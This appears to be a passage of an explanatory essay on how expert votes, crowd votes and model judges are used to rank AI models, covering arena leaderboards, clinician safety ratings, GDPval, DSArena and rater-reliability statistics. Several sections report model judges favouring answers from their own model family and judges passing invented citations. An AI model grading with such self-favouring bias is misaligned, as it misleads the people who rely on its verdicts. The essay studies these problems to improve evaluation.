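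Zhao and colleagues also checked 150 votes from the wider research community. Three of the paper's authors reviewed 50 each and found 17 too unfamiliar to judge. Of the other 133, they called 98 clearly reasonable, 23 debatable and 12 wrong. That 9% error rate is far below the 52% disagreement that Surge AI reported for crowd votes, but both groups had an interest in the votes they checked. SciArena's reviewers also judged whether a vote was acceptable, which is an easier standard to meet than matching a choice the reviewer made independently.

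The best evidence that these voters noticed different things comes from citations. The table compares SciArena with Search Arena, where members of the public vote on answers that use web search. A positive coefficient means that voters favoured answers with more of the feature:

| Feature | SciArena | Search Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.039 | 0.209 |
| Citations that support the text | 0.155 | 0.29 |
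| Irrelevant citations (or, on SciArena, contradictory ones) | −0.154 | 0.27 |
| Length of answer | 0.141 | 0.33 |

The public rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, while researchers penalised irrelevant ones. A model judged which citations on SciArena supported the text, so the coefficients depend partly on its accuracy. SciArena's plain format may also partly explain the weaker effect of length, but formatting alone would not easily explain why the two groups treated irrelevant citations in opposite ways.

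OpenAI's o3 led the ranking with 1,151 points, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 with 1,126 and GPT-5 with 1,123. Claude had only 341 battles, which implies a margin of error of very roughly 37 points, so its 25-point gap to o3 could be due to chance. The leader varied by field. In the published table, o3 came first in engineering and natural science, Gemini 3 Pro in healthcare, and Claude in the humanities and social sciences, but in the paper's text GPT-5 leads in natural science and the humanities.

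SciArena and Arena Expert rank o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in opposite orders, though both have plenty of votes for each model. Researchers voting on SciArena put o3 about 90 points ahead, while the public, voting on Arena Expert's expert-level prompts, put Gemini 21 points ahead. The sites differ in their tasks as well as their voters, and SciArena also supplies the sources and removes the formatting. Arena Expert's rankings therefore can't replace researchers' votes on their own questions.

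BiomedArena, which LMArena announced in partnership with DataTecnica, has a similar aim in biomedical research. DataTecnica helped build the CARDBiomedBench benchmark with a dementia research centre at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). NIH scientists were already using BiomedArena, and the partners planned tasks such as interpreting experimental data and forming hypotheses. They promised a public leaderboard, but the announcement contains no ranking of models by researchers' votes. Its claim that no current model reliably meets biomedical scientists' needs is based on benchmark results, so it doesn't show how those scientists would vote.

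### Preferred answers that can do harm

An arena vote records which answer an expert preferred, but the preferred answer may still be dangerous. In MOOVE (Massive Open Online Validation and Evaluation), clinicians also grade the answers. At Lausanne's university hospital, CHUV, 241 clinicians from 22 specialties wrote more than 3,700 realistic patient cases and contributed over 12,500 evaluations.

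*I Can't Believe It's Not Safer*, a study by Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, analysed 18,685 preferences that 736 clinicians in more than 28 countries expressed among 13 models. The sample is much larger than MedArena's, with about 2,900 preferences per model.

*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a later analysis of 26,804 preferences and more than 376,000 ratings from MOOVE, describes how the platform collects both. For a preference, a clinician reads two answers without knowing which models wrote them and picks the better one. For a rating, the clinician scores an answer from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including accuracy, which includes agreement with current guidelines, and harmlessness, which means avoiding dangerous recommendations.

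Elhassan and colleagues counted a score of −1 or lower as a clinically meaningful failure. They found that models that clinicians often preferred, or that scored well overall, could still have substantial failure rates for accuracy or harm. The failures also varied by specialty, so an overall figure could hide a weakness in one field. Clinicians supplied both the preferences and the ratings, so lay ignorance can't explain the mismatch between them.

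An invented example shows how the measures can come apart even if every clinician judges carefully. Two models answer the same 100 cases, and their dangerous answers fall on different cases:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent answers (+2) | 90 | 0 |
| Adequate answers (+1) | 0 | 98 |
| Dangerous answers (−2) | 10 | 2 |
| Average score | 1.60 | 0.94 |
| Cases in which clinicians prefer it | 90 | 10 |

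If clinicians always prefer the higher-scoring answer, A wins 90 of the 100 battles, which would put it about 380 points ahead on an arena. Its average score is also higher, but it gives five times as many dangerous answers. The arena counts every win equally, whether the losing answer was a little less thorough or could have killed the patient.

Preferences also combine several qualities. A clinician may choose a detailed treatment plan over a vague one and overlook a wrong dose, then notice it when a rating form includes a question about harm. Caution could also affect preferences. An answer that tells the patient to see a doctor may be safe but unhelpful, and *Preferred, Not Safer* examines whether clinicians mark it down when comparing two answers.

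Asking about each answer separately would also reveal cases in which both were unacceptable. Arena's "both are bad" button reveals some of these cases. Gostev (2026), in *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, a talk on Arena's data, reported how often voters used it in battles between the top 25 models. On expert-level software prompts, the share fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026. It fell less in medicine, finance and law. The public cast these votes, so they measure dissatisfaction and could miss a dangerous answer that reads well.

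Clinicians wrote some of MOOVE's cases to catch models out, so a model may fail more often in MOOVE than in ordinary use. A high failure rate in a popular model also doesn't prove that less popular models are safer, because they may fail even more often. Researchers have to compare failure rates across all the models to show that the preference ranking puts them in the wrong order for safety.

Elhassan and colleagues recommend reporting failure rates separately and by specialty. They also advise against using a preference leaderboard to judge safety unless it has been checked against a safety measure. A hospital with data on both failures and preferences could first rule out any model that fails too often in the specialties where it would be used, then choose among the rest based on its clinicians' preferences.

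## How do experts grade finished work, and can a model replace them?

Clinicians on MedArena spent a median of 55 seconds on each pair of answers. Grading a finished legal memo or financial model takes much longer, because the grader has to open the files, check the figures and consider what a client would do with the result. In 2025 OpenAI paid professionals to do this kind of grading for a benchmark called GDPval. In later tests of finished work, experts still wrote the tasks, but models did most of the grading.

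### Comparing a model's work with a professional's

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. It includes the occupations with the highest total wages in each sector, usually five, provided that at least 60% of the work was digital.

People with an average of 14 years' experience in these occupations wrote the tasks, basing them on their own work. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product made by a professional. Other experts then reviewed each task about five times. The full set has 1,320 tasks, of which OpenAI made 220 public. The experts estimated that the public tasks would take a professional nearly seven hours each on average.

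OpenAI recruited additional experts from the same occupations to grade the work. A grader read the request and the reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. The main score is how often a model's work beat or tied with the professional's. Removing the labels didn't always hide who had done the work, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

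In the October 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. It did especially well on layout, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy. Presentation mattered to these graders. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its files for errors and bad formatting before submitting them, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

The tasks still leave out much of professional work, including manual labour, conversations with colleagues and anything that needs a company's private software. The requests also give more detail than a busy manager might. When the researchers cut them to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble working out the missing context.

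### How far did the graders agree?

Patwardhan and colleagues scored agreement between two graders as 1 if they gave the same verdict, 0.5 if only one of them called a tie, and 0 if they gave opposite verdicts. Agreement averaged 70.8% between two experts and 65.7% between an expert and OpenAI's automated grader, a model judge based on GPT-5.

The 5-point difference is larger than it looks because some agreement happens by chance. Two graders choosing at random would score 50% without ties, or 56% if they could pick win, loss or tie. Above those baselines, the automated grader's agreement was between a quarter and a third lower than the experts'.

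The experts' own figure also shows how uncertain a single verdict is. The researchers took tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the professional and asked other experts how bad its work was. These experts rated it catastrophic about 3% of the time and bad another 26%, but 23% of the time they thought it was better than the professional's. Their most common rating was acceptable but weaker.

The automated grader agreed with experts less on work by OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with evidence that language models often favour their own answers. Experts agreed most with each other, and with the automated grader, on work by weak models, because weak work is easier to tell from a professional's. A grader tested mostly on weak models will therefore seem more reliable than it would be when comparing the strongest ones.

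OpenAI doesn't regard its grader as a full substitute for experts. It excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't grade them reliably, for example when a task needed internet access or involved sounds other than speech.

### The experts' part in later tests

Artificial Analysis used model judges in three tests that have been part of its Intelligence Index:

| Test | What experts do | What model judges do |
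|---|---|---|
| GDPval | write the tasks, produce the professional's version and grade | offer a cheaper alternative to expert grading |
| GDPval-AA | nothing beyond their work on the original GDPval tasks | compare two models' work |
| AA-Briefcase | build the projects and tasks | apply the scoring guide, compare analysis and presentation |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | help build the tasks and write the scoring guide | apply the guide, alongside automatic tests |

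GDPval-AA uses OpenAI's 220 public tasks. When it joined the index in January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro was the only judge, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. In June, Artificial Analysis replaced that single judge with a rotating panel of models and set human performance at 1,000 points. Claude Fable 5 had 1,818 points and GPT-5.5 had 1,531.

If these ratings work like Arena's, they would mean that the judges prefer Fable 5's work to a professional's about 99% of the time. Eight months earlier, human graders had put the best model slightly below the professionals. Models had improved greatly in the meantime, and the new version let them take up to 250 steps on a task. But the graders had also changed, and it is impossible to tell from the ratings how much of the jump came from that change. Experts would have to grade Fable 5's work to find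 out. The current version of GDPval-AA no longer uses human performance to fix the scale. Instead, it sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, at 1,600. The index dropped the test in October, though Artificial Analysis still runs it separately.

The company now calculates these ratings with Crowd-BT, a variant of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for judges who sometimes pick the worse work by mistake. If A should win 80% of the time and the judge is 90% reliable, the judge will pick A in 74% of matches. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit would give A a lead of 182 points, while Crowd-BT recovers the true lead of 241. The ratings still reflect any taste the judges share, because the company estimates their reliability from past GDPval-AA judgements and not by comparing them with experts.

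### Scoring guides and paired comparisons in AA-Briefcase

Experts from companies including Google, McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group spent months building the projects in AA-Briefcase, according to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026). A model may have to search emails, Slack messages and spreadsheets that contradict each other before writing a presentation for a company's board. AI models then grade the result in two ways.

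The first is a list of pass-or-fail checks, such as whether the model used the right evidence and reached the right conclusion. When the test came out in June, Claude Fable 5 had the highest pass rate but met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. The second is a pair of comparisons with another model's work, one for the quality of the analysis and one for presentation. Scoring these separately from the checks helps reveal work that looks polished but is wrong.

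The judge applying a check sees the task, the criterion and the submitted work, but not the source files. Artificial Analysis tells it to judge citations by whether they are present, specific and well formed. An invented but convincing citation could therefore pass unless the criterion contains the correct fact, whereas an expert with the source files could check the citation against them.

AA-Briefcase has three judges for each kind of grading, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The system assigns one judge to each verdict instead of having all three vote. A given check always has the same judge, whichever model's work it is grading. This makes the results easier to compare and limits the influence of any one judge.

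Suppose the Claude judge picks a Claude model in 60% of matches that are really even, and the other two judges are neutral. If Claude were the only judge, this bias would give Claude models a 70-point rating advantage. Spreading the matches over three judges cuts the advantage to 23 points, or less than 0.2 points on the Intelligence Index. In matches between Claude and OpenAI models, a similar bias in OpenAI's judge would cancel it out. But DeepSeek and Moonshot have no judge of their own, so their models would be at a small disadvantage against models from the three companies that do.

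### Would a maintainer accept the change?

The maintainers of an open-source project decide which changes go into it, and they may refuse a change that passes every automatic test. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) covers pull requests (PRs), or proposed changes, written by AI systems and checked by the automatic tests of a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified. METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed, after allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions. The AI systems dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike a human programmer, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

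If maintainers would reject half of the changes that pass the tests, a model that scores 60% produces only about 30 usable changes in every 100. Rejections could also change the order of two models. A model that scores 50% but writes tidier code, and has only 30% of its passing changes rejected, would rank higher, with 35 usable changes in every 100.

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, made the maintainer's decision the target of a new benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a scoring guide written by maintainers, which covers whether a change works, breaks anything else, and follows the project's style and conventions. In version 2.0, as Artificial Analysis runs it, some of these criteria are blocking, and a change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Other changes get a weighted score.

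Automatic tests and a single OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, grade the finished change, and no maintainer reads it. The model applies the parts of the guide that the tests can't. The score therefore predicts what the maintainer would decide, based on criteria the maintainer could think of in advance. Narrow criteria and automatic tests probably leave less room for the judge's preferences than a general question about which change is better. But with only one judge, nothing would offset a bias toward OpenAI's models.

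### The case for model judges

Expert grading is expensive. Patwardhan and colleagues collected three pieces of work from each model for each of the 220 tasks and had three people grade each piece. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, at more than an hour each. At the wages the researchers used, about $47 an hour, grading one model would cost more than $90,000. FrontierCode would need 396 code reviews per model. An organisation that ranks dozens of models, each at several effort settings, couldn't pay for this much grading every time a company released a new version.

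*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes model judges as the main substitute for collecting human preferences on a large scale. Model judges also let researchers repeat a grading exercise. Another team can run the same judge with the same instructions on the same work, and the same judge can grade models tested six months apart. Human experts may have left or become stricter in that time. This advantage lasts only as long as the developer keeps the judge available and unchanged.

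A model judge can also read a long report without tiring, and may catch a statistical mistake that a hurried reader misses. Some human judges of MT-Bench answers were willing to change their votes after reading GPT-4's argument.

The choice of judge matters a great deal, though. Tang and colleagues created pairs of conversations and planted a single flaw in one of each pair, such as an invented answer or a forgotten instruction. A judge got credit only if it picked the better conversation, located the flaw and named its type. The ratings of the 21 judges they tested spanned nearly 1,200 points. The strongest judge would almost never fail on a pair that the weakest would get right half the time. This method can find bad judges without experts having to label the pairs, but it can't show how a judge would choose between two sound pieces of work with different strengths.

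### Model judges on real data analyses

*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can replace human graders on finished work that people had requested. Visitors to the site upload their own data and a question, and two anonymous models each produce a full analysis, typically with a report of about 13 pages. The visitor then votes for one. Over four months, 779 people cast 2,038 votes on 12 models, and Claude Opus 5 came first. As on Arena, nobody checked the voters' credentials.

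The researchers then had three model judges repeat 500 of the comparisons and fitted a ranking to each judge's votes:

| Judge | Agreement with the human vote | Rank correlation with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.2% | 0.64 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 66.6% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.2% | 0.46 |

The three judges' agreement rates are almost identical, but their rankings differ quite a lot. A developer choosing by agreement rate would have had no reason to prefer one of them.

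Some of the disagreement between rankings is probably noise. With 500 comparisons, each model appears only about 83 times, and in the full data, models with just over 100 comparisons have margins of error of about 70 points. Only 81 points separate fifth place from tenth, so even a second group of human voters might put those models in a different order. Sun and colleagues don't report how well two groups of people would agree, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall is due to the judges.

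Noise can't explain all of the disagreement between the judges and the voters, because they favored different features. Voters chose the report with more figures in 69.7% of comparisons, while the judges chose it in 56.7%. That gap would be worth nearly 100 rating points to a model whose reports always had more figures than its rivals'. The judges more often chose the analysis that had used more tools and produced more files, and their explanations stressed validation and statistical support.

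The judges may have been right in some of these disagreements. In one comparison, a voter preferred a report with stronger charts, while all three judges chose the other one. Two of the judges noted that the report they chose handled incomplete follow-up times properly and didn't treat the lack of a significant difference as proof that two groups were the same. In 37 comparisons, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. The human voters chose the more correct report in 40.5% of these, while the judges chose it in 68% to 78%.

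That result doesn't prove that charts misled people. The judges themselves had decided which report was more correct, so naturally they usually voted for it. Independent statisticians would have to check the 37 pairs to settle who was right. Sun and colleagues also warn that a judge that rewards stated limitations and formal checks can undervalue a report that explores the data well and explains it clearly.

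### What happens when people disagree?

He, Shan and colleagues examined whether a judge's average agreement with people hides weak spots in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026). They reanalysed three sets of human ratings: 1,163 summaries of computer code, 400 commit messages (short notes that explain a change to a program) and 124 pieces of code rated for readability. Three to nine people had rated each item.

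Earlier studies usually combined the human ratings into one, often the median, and measured how closely a model judge agreed with it. They might then compare that agreement with how closely the raters agreed with each other. This comparison gives the judge an unfair advantage, because the median smooths out individual raters' quirks. The comparison by He and colleagues is fairer because it also tests each human rater against the median of the others.

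The table shows what this did to GPT-4's results on how well commit messages explained the reason for a change. The figures are Krippendorff's alpha, and the researchers grouped the messages by the gap between the highest and lowest human rating on a five-point scale:

| Messages | Share of all | Raters with each other | GPT-4 with the median | One rater with the median of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
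| All | 100% | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| No gap | 21% | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Gap of 1 point | 29% | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Gap of 2 points or more | 50% | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

GPT-4 did better than people by the usual comparison in the first row (0.75 against 0.69), but slightly worse than the fairer baseline of 0.78. The overall figure also doesn't show that people differed by at least 2 points on half of the messages.

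GPT-4 still seemed to have a small lead on those contested messages, but it was not statistically significant. When the researchers compared GPT-4 with individual raters instead of a median, its lead was still small but statistically significant.

Even a clear lead over human raters on contested items can be misleading. Suppose a researcher selects a code summary because two raters disagreed about it, one giving it 1 and the other 5. Their agreement will necessarily be low, and almost any third rater will look better by comparison. He and colleagues tested this by putting a human rater in the model judge's place. On contested summaries, rated for how well they covered the code, this person appeared to beat the other raters by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4 Turbo's lead on the same summaries was smaller, at 0.26 for Java and 0.30 for Python, so it was no evidence that the model understood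 the hard cases better than people did.

Newer models didn't clearly help. The researchers tried Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on nine combinations of task and criterion. Each model matched the human ratings better than the original study's best judge in at most four of the nine. The researchers used prompts that others had written for older models, so better instructions might have improved the results. On readability, two systems that combine several judgements did about as well as a human rater, so whether a model can replace a human rater depends on the task.

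These were also short pieces of text and code, and the readability raters were students, so the study doesn't show how well a model would grade a seven-hour legal task. But GDPval's experts often disagreed too, and He and colleagues recommend keeping human review for contested items.

### Why good average agreement can still give the wrong order

Items that experts disagree on matter most when two models are close. Experts and model judges will both detect the difference if one model produces working spreadsheets and the other produces broken ones. When both spreadsheets work, the result depends on questions that divide experts, such as whether a shorter summary is worth a missing detail. A model judge can have a high average agreement rate with experts because of the easy comparisons and still be of little help with the close ones.

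A panel of model judges can't remove a preference they all share. The three judges in DSArena came from three different companies, but on average they gave less weight to figures than people did. A judge's preference for models from its own family is easier to reduce, because organisers can choose judges from other companies.

One remedy is to let a model judge grade everything, have experts grade a random sample, and use the sample to correct the judge's results. How much expert time this saves depends on the agreement rate $a$. If the two models are close, there are no ties and the judge's own verdicts cost almost nothing, the share of expert comparisons still needed is

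$$1 - (2a-1)^2$$

It takes about 1,070 expert comparisons to detect that one model wins 53% of the time. The next table shows how many would still be necessary with the help of a model judge:

| Judge's agreement with experts | Expert comparisons still needed |
|---|---|
| 50% (chance) | 1,070 |
| 67% | about 950 |
| 80% | about 680 |
| 90% | about 390 |

A model judge that agrees with experts about two-thirds of the time, as in DSArena, would save only around a tenth of their work. In GDPval, two experts agreed with each other only slightly more often, so much higher agreement may be hard to reach on tasks where professionals differ.

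A model judge could rank two models without any experts when the gap between them is wide. Claude Opus 5 won 88.5% of its comparisons on DSArena and Gemini 3.1 Pro won 14.5%. A bias of 13 percentage points, as large as the one for figures, couldn't reverse their order.

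## Do the judgements of a few experts hold for other experts, fields and users?

Three people graded each piece of work in GDPval, and the only experts in the check behind Chatbot Arena were two graduate students. Anyone who relies on such results assumes that many other people would judge the models as these few did. A law firm needs to know whether other lawyers would agree with the lawyers on a panel. A company with many departments needs to know whether its engineers and accountants would rank the models in the same order, and the maker of a public chatbot needs to know whether ordinary users would. Adding more lawyers to the panel helps answer the law firm's question, but it does much less to answer the other two.

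### How many raters are enough?

Researchers in language testing have long used generalizability theory to plan panels of raters. The theory treats the raters in a study as a sample of all the people the organisers would have accepted, and estimates how well their average scores would match those of another sample. To do this, it splits the variation in the scores into parts. One part, $\sigma^2_p$, comes from real differences between the things the raters scored. The residual part, $\sigma^2_e$, comes from chance and from raters who disagree about which things are better. With $n$ raters,

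$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_p + \sigma^2_e/n}$$

Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly the expected correlation between the average scores of two separate panels of the same size.

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, works through an example in which three people score 120 emails in which learners of English ask a professor for more time. Kishore simulated the scores, so the figures don't describe real raters. The variance between emails was 0.871 and the residual variance was 0.391, so a single rater has a reliability of 0.871/(0.871 + 0.391), or 0.69. Averaging three raters' scores divides the residual variance by three, which raises the reliability to 0.87. Each extra rater adds less. A fourth would raise the reliability to 0.90, and reaching 0.96 would take ten raters.

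The raters in this example also differed in strictness, with a variance of 0.145. The formula leaves this out because a rater who takes half a point off every email doesn't change how the emails rank. Strictness matters if different raters grade different models, since a model could then rank lower because its grader was harsh. Side-by-side comparisons avoid this problem because a strict rater is equally strict with both answers.

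Reliability also depends on how much the rated items differ. If the same raters had scored emails of much more similar quality, with a variance of 0.087 instead of 0.871, the reliability of three raters would have dropped from 0.87 to 0.40, and it would have taken 30 raters to get back to 0.87. A panel that works well on a mixture of strong and weak models may therefore be far too small to rank the leading ones.

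### Experts who seem to disagree

In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026) had a very small panel judge very similar work in lung-cancer research. They asked six models to plan an analysis of public genetic data that would predict which patients respond to immunotherapy. For some attempts, the models could use a package of research instructions and tools. Two experts scored all 21 results on a seven-point scale without knowing how the models had produced them.

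The results made with the package scored 5.50 on average, and the others 5.11. That difference of 0.39 points was smaller than the average gap of 0.67 between the two experts' scores for the same piece of work. The intraclass correlation, which estimates reliability by comparing the differences between pieces of work with the disagreement between raters, was −0.15 for a single expert's score. The estimate can be negative, even though true reliability can't, when the pieces differ very little and the raters disagree.

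The two experts didn't necessarily have very different standards. A gap of 0.67 is modest on a seven-point scale, and both evidently thought most of the work was fairly good. But their averaged scores had a standard deviation of only about half a point within each group, so there were few clear differences for them to agree on. Two experts were too few to rank such similar work, and another pair could easily have produced a different order.

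An imprecise result can also look like disagreement. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026) tested how well ten models plan chemistry experiments. The models had to work out which of 20 possible mechanisms lay behind a simulated reaction. Two researchers with chemistry expertise independently scored 60 of the models' written explanations, six from each model, on two skills. The table gives the rank correlations between the two researchers, with 95% intervals in brackets:

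| Skill | Across 60 explanations | Across ten models' averages |
|---|---|---|
| Designing an experiment that separates the possible mechanisms | 0.727 (0.510 to 0.901) | 0.596 (−0.264 to 0.913) |
| Predicting what each mechanism would lead to | 0.651 (0.445 to 0.810) | 0.940 (0.757 to 1.000) |

For the design of experiments, the interval for agreement across models runs from mild opposition to almost perfect agreement. On individual explanations, the two researchers agreed about design at least as well as they did about prediction. The wide interval is therefore more likely to reflect too little data (ten averages, each from six scores between 0 and 2) than disagreement among chemists about which models design good experiments. If several models have similar averages, one changed score can move a model several places.

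The two researchers were also labmates. Even their very high agreement on prediction may partly reflect shared training, so it might not extend to chemists from other laboratories.

### Why ten models are too few

More raters make each ranking more precise, but they don't increase the number of models that the two rankings have in common. That number limits what a rank correlation can show about other models. A common approximation for the 95% interval around ρ, with $n$ models, is

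$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(\rho) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

The function artanh stretches the scale near 1, where correlations have less room to vary, and tanh converts the result back. For ρ = 0.8 and ten models, artanh gives 1.10 and the margin is 0.74. The limits are therefore 0.36 and 1.84 on the stretched scale, or 0.34 and 0.95 as correlations:

| Models compared | Approximate 95% interval if ρ = 0.8 |
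|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 to 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.55 to 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.67 to 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.72 to 0.86 |

The correlation of 0.71 between clinicians on MedArena and the public on Arena is based on seven models and, by the same formula, has an interval of about −0.09 to 0.95. VisionArena's correlation of 0.87 between experts and the crowd is based on 17 models, which gives a narrower interval of 0.67 to 0.95.

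These intervals treat the ten models as a sample of those researchers could have compared. A buyer choosing among only those ten only needs to consider errors in the two rankings. But a claim that experts and the public "rank models alike" is usually meant to cover next year's models too, and ten models are weak support for it.

### Why more experts from one field don't help

Experts in different fields may favour different models, either because the models' abilities vary from field to field or because the experts' standards do. Generalizability theory treats this as a separate source of variation. With $F$ fields, $N$ experts in total and the same number in each field, the reliability of the panel's ranking as a guide to experts in general is

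$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_{mf}/F + \sigma^2_e/N}$$

Here $\sigma^2_m$ is the variance between models across all fields. The model-by-field variance, $\sigma^2_{mf}$, measures how much models move up or down from one field to another. Suppose $\sigma^2_m$ is 1, $\sigma^2_{mf}$ is 0.5 and the residual variance, $\sigma^2_e$, is 1. These figures are invented, but they show how the choice of experts affects the result:

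| Panel | Reliability as a guide to experts in general |
|---|---|
| 30 experts from one field | 0.65 |
| 1,000 experts from one field | 0.67 |
| 5 experts, one from each of five fields | 0.77 |
| 30 experts, six from each of five fields | 0.88 |
| 30 experts, one from each of 30 fields | 0.95 |

With 30 experts from one field, the residual variance is down to 1/30, but the model-by-field variance is still 0.5. Another 970 experts from the same field would barely help. Five experts, each from a different field, do better than a thousand from one field, because the model-by-field variance shrinks only when the panel covers more fields.

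The same thing happens when researchers use model judges. In Kishore's simulated data, one model judge that scored every email five times had a reliability of 0.78, while three different model judges that each scored every email once had a reliability of 0.87. The single judge's scores were very consistent, but the other two judges would have put the emails in a somewhat different order.

A law firm that only wants to know what lawyers think can count the model-by-field variance as part of what it is measuring. Thirty lawyers would then have a reliability of 1.5/(1.5 + 1/30), or 0.98. The same votes from the same panel would have mediocre reliability for a company with many departments.

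Experts usually judge tasks from their own fields, so the model-by-field variance mixes differences between tasks with differences between judges. A company choosing one model for all its departments may not need to separate the two, since its doctors, for example, will mostly give the model medical tasks.

There is some evidence that fields differ. SciArena's leading model varied between groups of disciplines, and models' failure rates in MOOVE varied by medical specialty. But neither result gives a value for $\sigma^2_{mf}$ that could replace the invented 0.5.

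### What 105 computer scientists can show

A large panel can still represent a narrow group of experts. In *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 105 computer scientists compare research ideas from 24 AI systems. Fourteen were ordinary models, and ten were research agents, which guide a model through several steps of planning and criticism. Each system received the titles and abstracts of the papers cited in a real publication and had to propose a new method without looking anything up. A researcher who reported knowing the subject then read two anonymous proposals and chose the one more worth investing time and resources in. After more than 6,000 votes, GPT-5.1 came first.

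To see whether the ranking depended on particular people, the team recalculated it 200 times, each time with a random half of the researchers. The average correlation with the full ranking was 0.980. This is high partly because each half's votes also count towards the full ranking. Two separate halves would probably have a correlation of about 0.92 with each other (2 × 0.98² − 1), which is still very high. The systems' ratings also spanned more than 600 points, which made many systems easy to tell apart and so helped keep the rankings similar.

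Individual votes were much less consistent. When two researchers judged the same pair of ideas, they agreed on the overall verdict 56.8% of the time. Random votes would have scored about 50.6% if ties earn half credit, as the paper describes. The paper also reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61, which is hard to reconcile with agreement so close to chance, so the true level of agreement is unclear. Even if it was low, thousands of votes could average out random disagreements.

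The team also removed one of eight areas of computer science at a time, such as robotics or computer vision. The resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.998 with the full ranking. This is very weak evidence that the areas agree, because the other seven areas count in both rankings and keep the correlation high even if the areas differ. With the invented variances above, the rankings from any two fields would have a correlation of at most 0.67, but removing one of eight equally large fields would still leave a correlation of about 0.996 with the full ranking. Comparing each area's own ranking with the ranking from the other seven would be a much more sensitive test.

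The areas also had many researchers in common, so the panel was closer to a single community than to eight. On average, each person claimed expertise in nearly five of the eight areas. Of the 105 researchers, 89 listed natural language processing and 81 named large language models as a research interest, but only 16 listed planning and symbolic AI.

Chen and colleagues tried the same method with four experts in biology and four in physics, who each compared about 50 pairs of ideas. Both groups put four systems in the same order as the computer scientists. A random ordering of four systems would match one time in 24, so two matches are encouraging. But the best and worst of the four were 464 points apart in the main ranking, which made part of the order easy to get right.

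The size of the gaps between systems may differ more across fields than their order does. The computer scientists put GPT-5.1 only 17 points ahead of AI-Researcher, an agent built on the model DeepSeek V3.2, which means GPT-5.1 would be expected to win about 52% of battles between the two. The physicists put it 269 points ahead, which raises the expected win rate to 82%. Four physicists are too few to measure this gap precisely, but a company deciding whether to pay more for the better system would need to know which figure applied.

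The panel leaves out most professions, including law, teaching and medical practice, which rarely involve proposing a new research method. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the votes show only which ideas looked promising.

Removing raters also can't reveal a preference that all of them share. When the team corrected for the length of the proposals, the new ranking correlated with the original at only 0.84, a much larger change than dropping half the researchers caused. If the researchers favoured longer proposals regardless of quality, a second panel of computer scientists would probably have made the same mistake.

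### Do individual users agree with the overall ranking?

Experts might predict the average user's preferences well but still predict an individual's poorly. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) used an early set of Chatbot Arena votes on 20 models to calculate a separate Bradley–Terry ranking for each of the 115 users who had voted in at least 25 battles. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall one was 0.04, and the correlation was below 0.1 for 57% of users. They conclude that a single leaderboard is "actively misleading" for choosing a model.

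Much of this apparent disagreement could be noise. The users had submitted 59 different prompts on average, or about six battles per model. Six evenly matched battles give a rating with a standard error of around 140 points. If the models' true ratings have a standard deviation of 100 points, a user with exactly the same tastes as the crowd would produce a ranking that correlates with the overall one at only about 0.58. For a user with 25 battles, the expected correlation would be about 0.41.

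Noise of this kind doesn't fully explain an average correlation as low as 0.04. The method of calculation may explain the rest, because the average was 0.43 when Gârbacea and colleagues calculated Elo ratings from the same votes. They suggest the Bradley–Terry model is more sensitive to individual preferences. But the users' preferences were the same in both calculations, and the Bradley–Terry model is known to be unreliable with so little data. If an AI model has won all its battles, its best-fitting rating is infinite, so one or two lucky wins can put a rarely seen model at the top. Elo changes ratings in small steps, which keeps rarely seen models near the middle.

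The Elo figure of 0.43 is therefore probably the better guide, and it isn't far below what noise alone might produce. A direct test would be to draw 59 votes at random from the whole crowd, treat them as one person's votes, and repeat this many times. These simulated users would differ only by chance, so if real users' correlations were lower than theirs, the gap would reflect differences in real users' tastes or prompts. Gârbacea and colleagues instead tested whether the correlations differed from zero, which can't separate taste from noise.

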